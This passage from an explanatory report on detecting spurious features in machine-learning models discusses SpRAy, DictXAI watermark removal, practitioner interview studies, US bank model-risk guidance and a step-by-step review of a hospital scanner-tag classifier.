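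Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced good groups, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and a developer who didn't might have accepted the wrong groups. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the staining colour. On Blond, it often grouped them by background colour. These may have been real cues that nobody had planned, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

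On the five datasets with usable labels, replacing the true labels with SpRAy's lowered the mean of the average group accuracy by 0.8 points (Group DRO) to 3.9 points (last-layer retraining). The effect on the direction penalty was inconsistent. Its result fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is worse than no repair, but rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric version of Squares.

### Choosing a repaired model with too few examples

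That rise can't be due to better labels, because the true labels are perfect by definition. Delzer and Bender attribute it to how they chose among repaired models. Each method has settings, such as the layer in which to remove a direction, and they kept the settings that gave the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a small group has only two images, classifying one more correctly raises this average by 12.5 points.

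Trying many settings makes it likely that at least one model will score well by luck. Suppose a repaired model is right for only 30% of the cases in a small group. It has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right and appears completely successful.

The researchers saw the effects in their own results. For projection on the asymmetric version of Blond, removing the direction at layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but removing it at layer 6 gave the best test result. On Follicles, the projection model they chose had a test result of 76.6%, but one that differed only in how they calculated the direction would have reached 81.1%. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had fewer settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that scored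 well only by chance.

This makes the ranking of the methods less certain, especially where they differ by only a few points. The study also covers only one type of network, two-class image tasks and one known cue at a time. For a developer with a similar dataset, finding another 50 conflicting cases for validation may help more than trying another repair method.

### Removing a watermark from the training images

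Most of these methods repair one model and leave the original images unchanged, so the next network trained on those images can learn the same cue. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026), Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues instead try to remove the cue from the data.

Their method, DictXAI, describes each image *x* as a sum of patterns dⱼ from a large dictionary, such as short pen strokes that software has learned from the images. It chooses the amounts αⱼ that minimise

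½ ‖ Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x ‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

The first part rewards a close match to the image, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero. Whatever the patterns can't reproduce stays in the image as a remainder. The method then attributes the network's prediction to the patterns instead of the pixels. To remove a pattern from an image, the developer subtracts αⱼdⱼ.

The researchers added a watermark to every training picture of the digit 6. The watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places or a small signature, each used in a separate experiment. They ranked the patterns by how much their attributions overlapped with the watermark, removed the highest-ranked patterns from the training pictures, and trained new networks. They tested the new networks on pictures in which the watermark was equally common for all ten digits.

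At its best setting, DictXAI came within 0.7 percentage points of a network trained on clean pictures for the stripe, matched it for the dotted line, and came within 0.2 points for the signature. It did this by removing 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the patterns, respectively. Removing pixels chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation worked less well, and its best results required removing 7.5%, 9.6% and 5.7% of the pixels. Four other methods, including one that calculated Shapley values for patches, did no better than the unrepaired network on the stripe and the dotted line.

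The pictures suggest why. Blanking out pixels or patches left grey areas with sharp edges, and some of the other methods distorted the whole picture. A network can use these traces as a new cue. DictXAI left only a faint mark where the watermark had been.

However, Schnake and colleagues ranked the patterns using a mask that showed exactly where the watermark was, and compared many settings on test pictures in which the watermark no longer predicted the digit. A developer who discovers a watermark might be able to draw the mask, but would still need pictures in which the watermark conflicts with the label to decide how many patterns to remove.

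## How teams use these checks before deployment

Importance scores are mostly a check that engineers run on their own models before release. Bhatt and colleagues found this in a study published in January 2020, for which they interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so described how organisations had used them, and most of this second group came from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practices for AI.

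Among organisations that used explanations, feature importance was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Engineers used the scores to check, for example, whether the most important features made sense. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by the model's decisions. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole, so reviewers worked from explanations of single predictions. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explanations, and that providing them sometimes became a formality.

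These findings describe practice before 2020, at organisations unusually interested in responsible AI. Krishna and colleagues' 2022 interviews don't show whether practice has changed, because the researchers chose data scientists who already used methods such as LIME and SHAP.

### A credit-risk review and a cheek-raise detector

One organisation in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Risk analysts then stress-tested it, and loan officers and other decision-makers checked its outputs. Finally, the analysts reviewed Shapley values to make sure the model used the same features as a person would.

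The organisation presented each feature's absolute Shapley value as a percentage of the total, along with the direction of its effect. In the scanner example, if a patient's clinical sign and tag both pointed to disease, the tag would get 61% and the clinical sign 39%. An analyst who knew what the tag was would see the problem at once. But if the table contained six copies of the tag, each copy would get 10%, and the clinical sign would be at the top of the list.

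The data scientists choose the model by its accuracy before the analysts check it, so the analysts may never see a safer alternative.

Another organisation detected facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its engineers expected a smile detector to use the mouth, and heatmaps showed that it did. A detector for raised cheeks, trained on the same videos with different labels, also relied on the mouth. People often raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth was a good proxy for the label. The engineers accepted this reliance in the smile detector but not in the cheek-raise detector. A direct test of this reliance would use videos of people who raise their cheeks without smiling, for example when they squint.

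To make it easier to see what a model relied on, the organisation split some tasks into parts. For drowsiness, it trained separate networks to detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then combined their outputs in a simple model. A reviewer can read the simple model's weights, but each network could still have the same fault as the cheek-raise detector.

The engineers could review the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames. At one second per frame, that would take more than three years without a break. They learned little from averaging the heatmaps. They considered clustering them, as in SpRAy, but people would still have had to label the clusters.

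Bhatt and colleagues conclude that simple gradient-based methods can detect spurious correlations. The cheek-raise case supports this for a cue that appeared where the engineers already knew what to expect. It is weaker evidence that these methods can detect unknown cues, and engineers can't report in interviews how many cues they missed.

### What data scientists noticed in the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists can use explanation tools to find faults. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into an exercise with a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

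Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Six used an additive model with a curve for each feature, like the later pneumonia model, and the other five used SHAP with a model made of many decision trees. The researchers asked about each problem area and counted a data scientist as having noticed the problem if they showed any confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
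|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in values | An age of 38, the average, replaced the real age for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| The same information twice | Two columns for education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
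| Too few examples | A request to improve the model using 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The first four problems were in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities. They did much better on the last two, where the questions came close to naming the problem. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots 5.6 out of 7 on average.

An age of exactly 38 was a spurious feature. It predicted a high income only because of how missing values had been filled in, and the model's predictions rose sharply at that age. One participant noticed the rise and didn't know the reason for it, but decided it made sense because the plot showed it clearly. Another was satisfied after finding that averages in the data agreed with SHAP. But the model had learned the pattern from the same data, so this agreement couldn't reveal whether the pattern was an error.

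Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real explanations. The others saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important.

The people who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable. But their ratings of how reasonable the explanations were and how ready the model was for deployment did not differ significantly from the others' ratings. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above neutral. As in the experiment with 200 people and dog-breed classifiers, people often did not reject a model they had doubts about.

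Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One, who saw plots with rearranged feature names, wrote that a college education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white together indicated a high income, which "makes actual sense". Another, who saw the real plots, said that widowed people were likely to earn more because they inherit assets.

Few participants understood the numbers, although everyone had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in the plots for single predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand the plots at all, and many of them thought the scores were the labels or the model's predictions.

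The additive model's plots were easier to read than SHAP's. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops the additive-model tool, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The survey doesn't show that explanations made people more willing to deploy the model, because every participant saw some. It could also have missed a small effect of rearranging the names, and participants' answers had no consequences for them. The safer conclusion is that many data scientists who are given a plot don't examine it critically. People with more experience and those who read the plots more accurately tended to give lower deployment ratings, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. But one participant with two months of experience questioned the rise at around age 38, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the rearranged explanations.

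### Expert intuition as the standard

Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the "implicit ground truth" for explanations. Many considered an explanation successful if it came close to what an expert would expect.

This standard confuses whether the explanation describes the model correctly with whether the model uses the right features. If a model relies on a scanner tag, a correct explanation should look wrong to a doctor. A team that chooses its explanation method by how sensible the results look may therefore reject the method that would have revealed this reliance. The credit-risk organisation found that the Shapley values it used matched human intuition, while LIME's explanations did not. Bhatt and colleagues cite evidence that LIME's results vary with its random samples, which is a better reason to distrust it than a mismatch with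 intuition.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) gives a different standard, in which a person's expectation of how a system will behave should match what it does. Someone who correctly predicts that the scanner model will follow the tag meets this standard, and can still reject the model. A reviewer can test an explanation by using it to predict what will happen when an input changes, and then changing the input. Judging whether the model should behave that way is a separate question that requires medical knowledge.

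A bad model can also pass review because its feature ranking matches what experts expect. When the table contains copies of the tag, a doctor may see the expected clinical sign at the top of the list even though the model relies on the tag.

The opposite mistake is to reject a real pattern because it is surprising. An insurer who removed the asthma rule from the pneumonia model would make its predictions worse. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study was suspicious because marital status was the strongest predictor of income, and asked whether a bank should then approve loans for married people but not single people. That is a good objection to using the model for lending, but it doesn't show that the pattern is false. If analysts limit a model to the features they would use themselves, it can't find useful predictors they have overlooked.

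Teams still need expert knowledge to recognise a spurious feature. But they should investigate when a result surprises the experts, and keep checking even when the results look as expected.

### Sensitivity analysis in bank model validation

In 2011, US bank regulators included sensitivity analysis in their guidance on model validation. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) divides validation into three parts: checking that the design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. It also advises banks to review each model at least once a year.

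The OCC (2011), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve advised banks to make small changes to a model's inputs and check that its outputs stayed within an expected range. They also advised banks to vary several inputs together to look for interactions, try extreme values, and repeat the tests after deployment. If a test revealed a problem, managers could change the model, rely on it less, limit its use, or develop a new approach.

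Small changes to the scanner tag can greatly understate a model's reliance on it, as the earlier sensitivity tests showed. A reviewer who reversed the tag completely would see the effect, but would still have to know that the tag shouldn't affect the output. The regulators addressed this separately by advising banks to assess their choice of variables and how those variables affect the output.

They also warned that a close match with a benchmark model can give a bank false comfort. In the scanner example, a second model trained on the same hospital's data would probably rely on the tag too, so the two would agree.

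On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't mention sensitivity analysis. It suggests that, for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the model's theory, but it doesn't define those measures. It also lists tests on data from outside the training sample and from other periods, and it still includes comparing outputs with real outcomes.

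A bank can still run sensitivity tests under the new guidance, but it could decide that importance scores are enough. That would weaken its checks if it had previously varied inputs across their full range. But the old tests were not always that thorough. The consulting firm KPMG argues that the 2011 guidance often led to testing designed to tick boxes for sensitivity and stability.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, but still covers other AI models, such as credit risk classifiers. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The previous threshold was $1 billion, according to law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for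 departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

### A review of the scanner-tag model

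A reviewer at the training hospital could combine the checks in six steps. Researchers have mostly studied these checks separately, so their results don't show how well the whole procedure would work.

1. Before anyone computes a score, the reviewer and a doctor write down which features should matter, in which direction, and which should have no effect. Here, a positive clinical sign should raise the predicted risk and the tag should do nothing. If they wrote down only the expected directions, the tag could pass. A written list also makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards, as some of Kaur and colleagues' participants did. But it won't expose a feature that has the expected direction for a bad reason.

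2. The reviewer scores related features in groups, using log-loss as well as accuracy. Shuffling both copies of a duplicated tag together costs 40 points of accuracy, whereas shuffling one costs only 5. This step can underestimate the model's reliance on the scanner if the group leaves out a proxy such as the image resolution. It also gives no score to a cue in an image that has no column of its own.

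3. The reviewer investigates every result that contradicts the list. The tag should have had no effect, so the reviewer asks the staff who run the scanners when and why each tag appears. Their answer can distinguish a tag that identifies a clinic from one that staff add after the diagnosis. The evidence has to come from outside the dataset, because checking the data again would only confirm the pattern. A spurious feature that matches everyone's expectations won't prompt any questions.

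4. The reviewer changes the suspected feature in real cases and records the predicted risk as well as the decision. Reversing the tag of a patient with a positive sign and tag lowers the risk from 97% to 31%. This confirms that the model relies on the tag. It doesn't show how often the tag will mislead the model elsewhere, and it can miss reliance that passes through a proxy the reviewer left unchanged.

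5. The reviewer measures accuracy on conflicting cases and at another site. On held-out patients, the model is always right when the tag agrees with the diagnosis and always wrong when it conflicts. To test a repaired model, the reviewer needs more conflicting cases than a small sample provides. Among 1,000 held-out patients, about 100 would have a conflicting tag, and if the model got 80 of them right, its true accuracy in that group would probably be between 71% and 87%. At the second hospital, where the original model is 50% accurate, 200 patients would be enough to show that it falls far short of 90%. But a second site can miss a problem if staff there use their scanners or treat their patients in the same way as at the first.

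6. The reviewer decides where staff may use the model and records the reasons. If staff add the tag after the diagnosis, the model should not use it anywhere. If the tag only identifies a clinic, the decision depends on the patients, and removing it raises overall accuracy when more than a quarter of them come from the second hospital. After retraining, the reviewer repeats steps 2 to 5, because the new model may rely on the image resolution instead.

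The record should list the exact version of the model, the expectations from step 1, the test results, the hospitals where staff may use the model, and the conditions for reopening the review. If the hospital keeps the tag, for example, staff can compare it with later confirmed diagnoses and reopen the review if the two agree for fewer than 80% of patients, because below that level the model without the tag is more accurate. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted to monitor features in a similar way, by checking which features had both drifted since training and had a large effect on the model. The hospital should also track how often doctors overrule the model, as the 2011 bank guidance recommended. It would be an early warning if doctors often corrected the model's predictions for patients with a positive tag but no clinical sign, although doctors who trust the model too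 much may not make these corrections.
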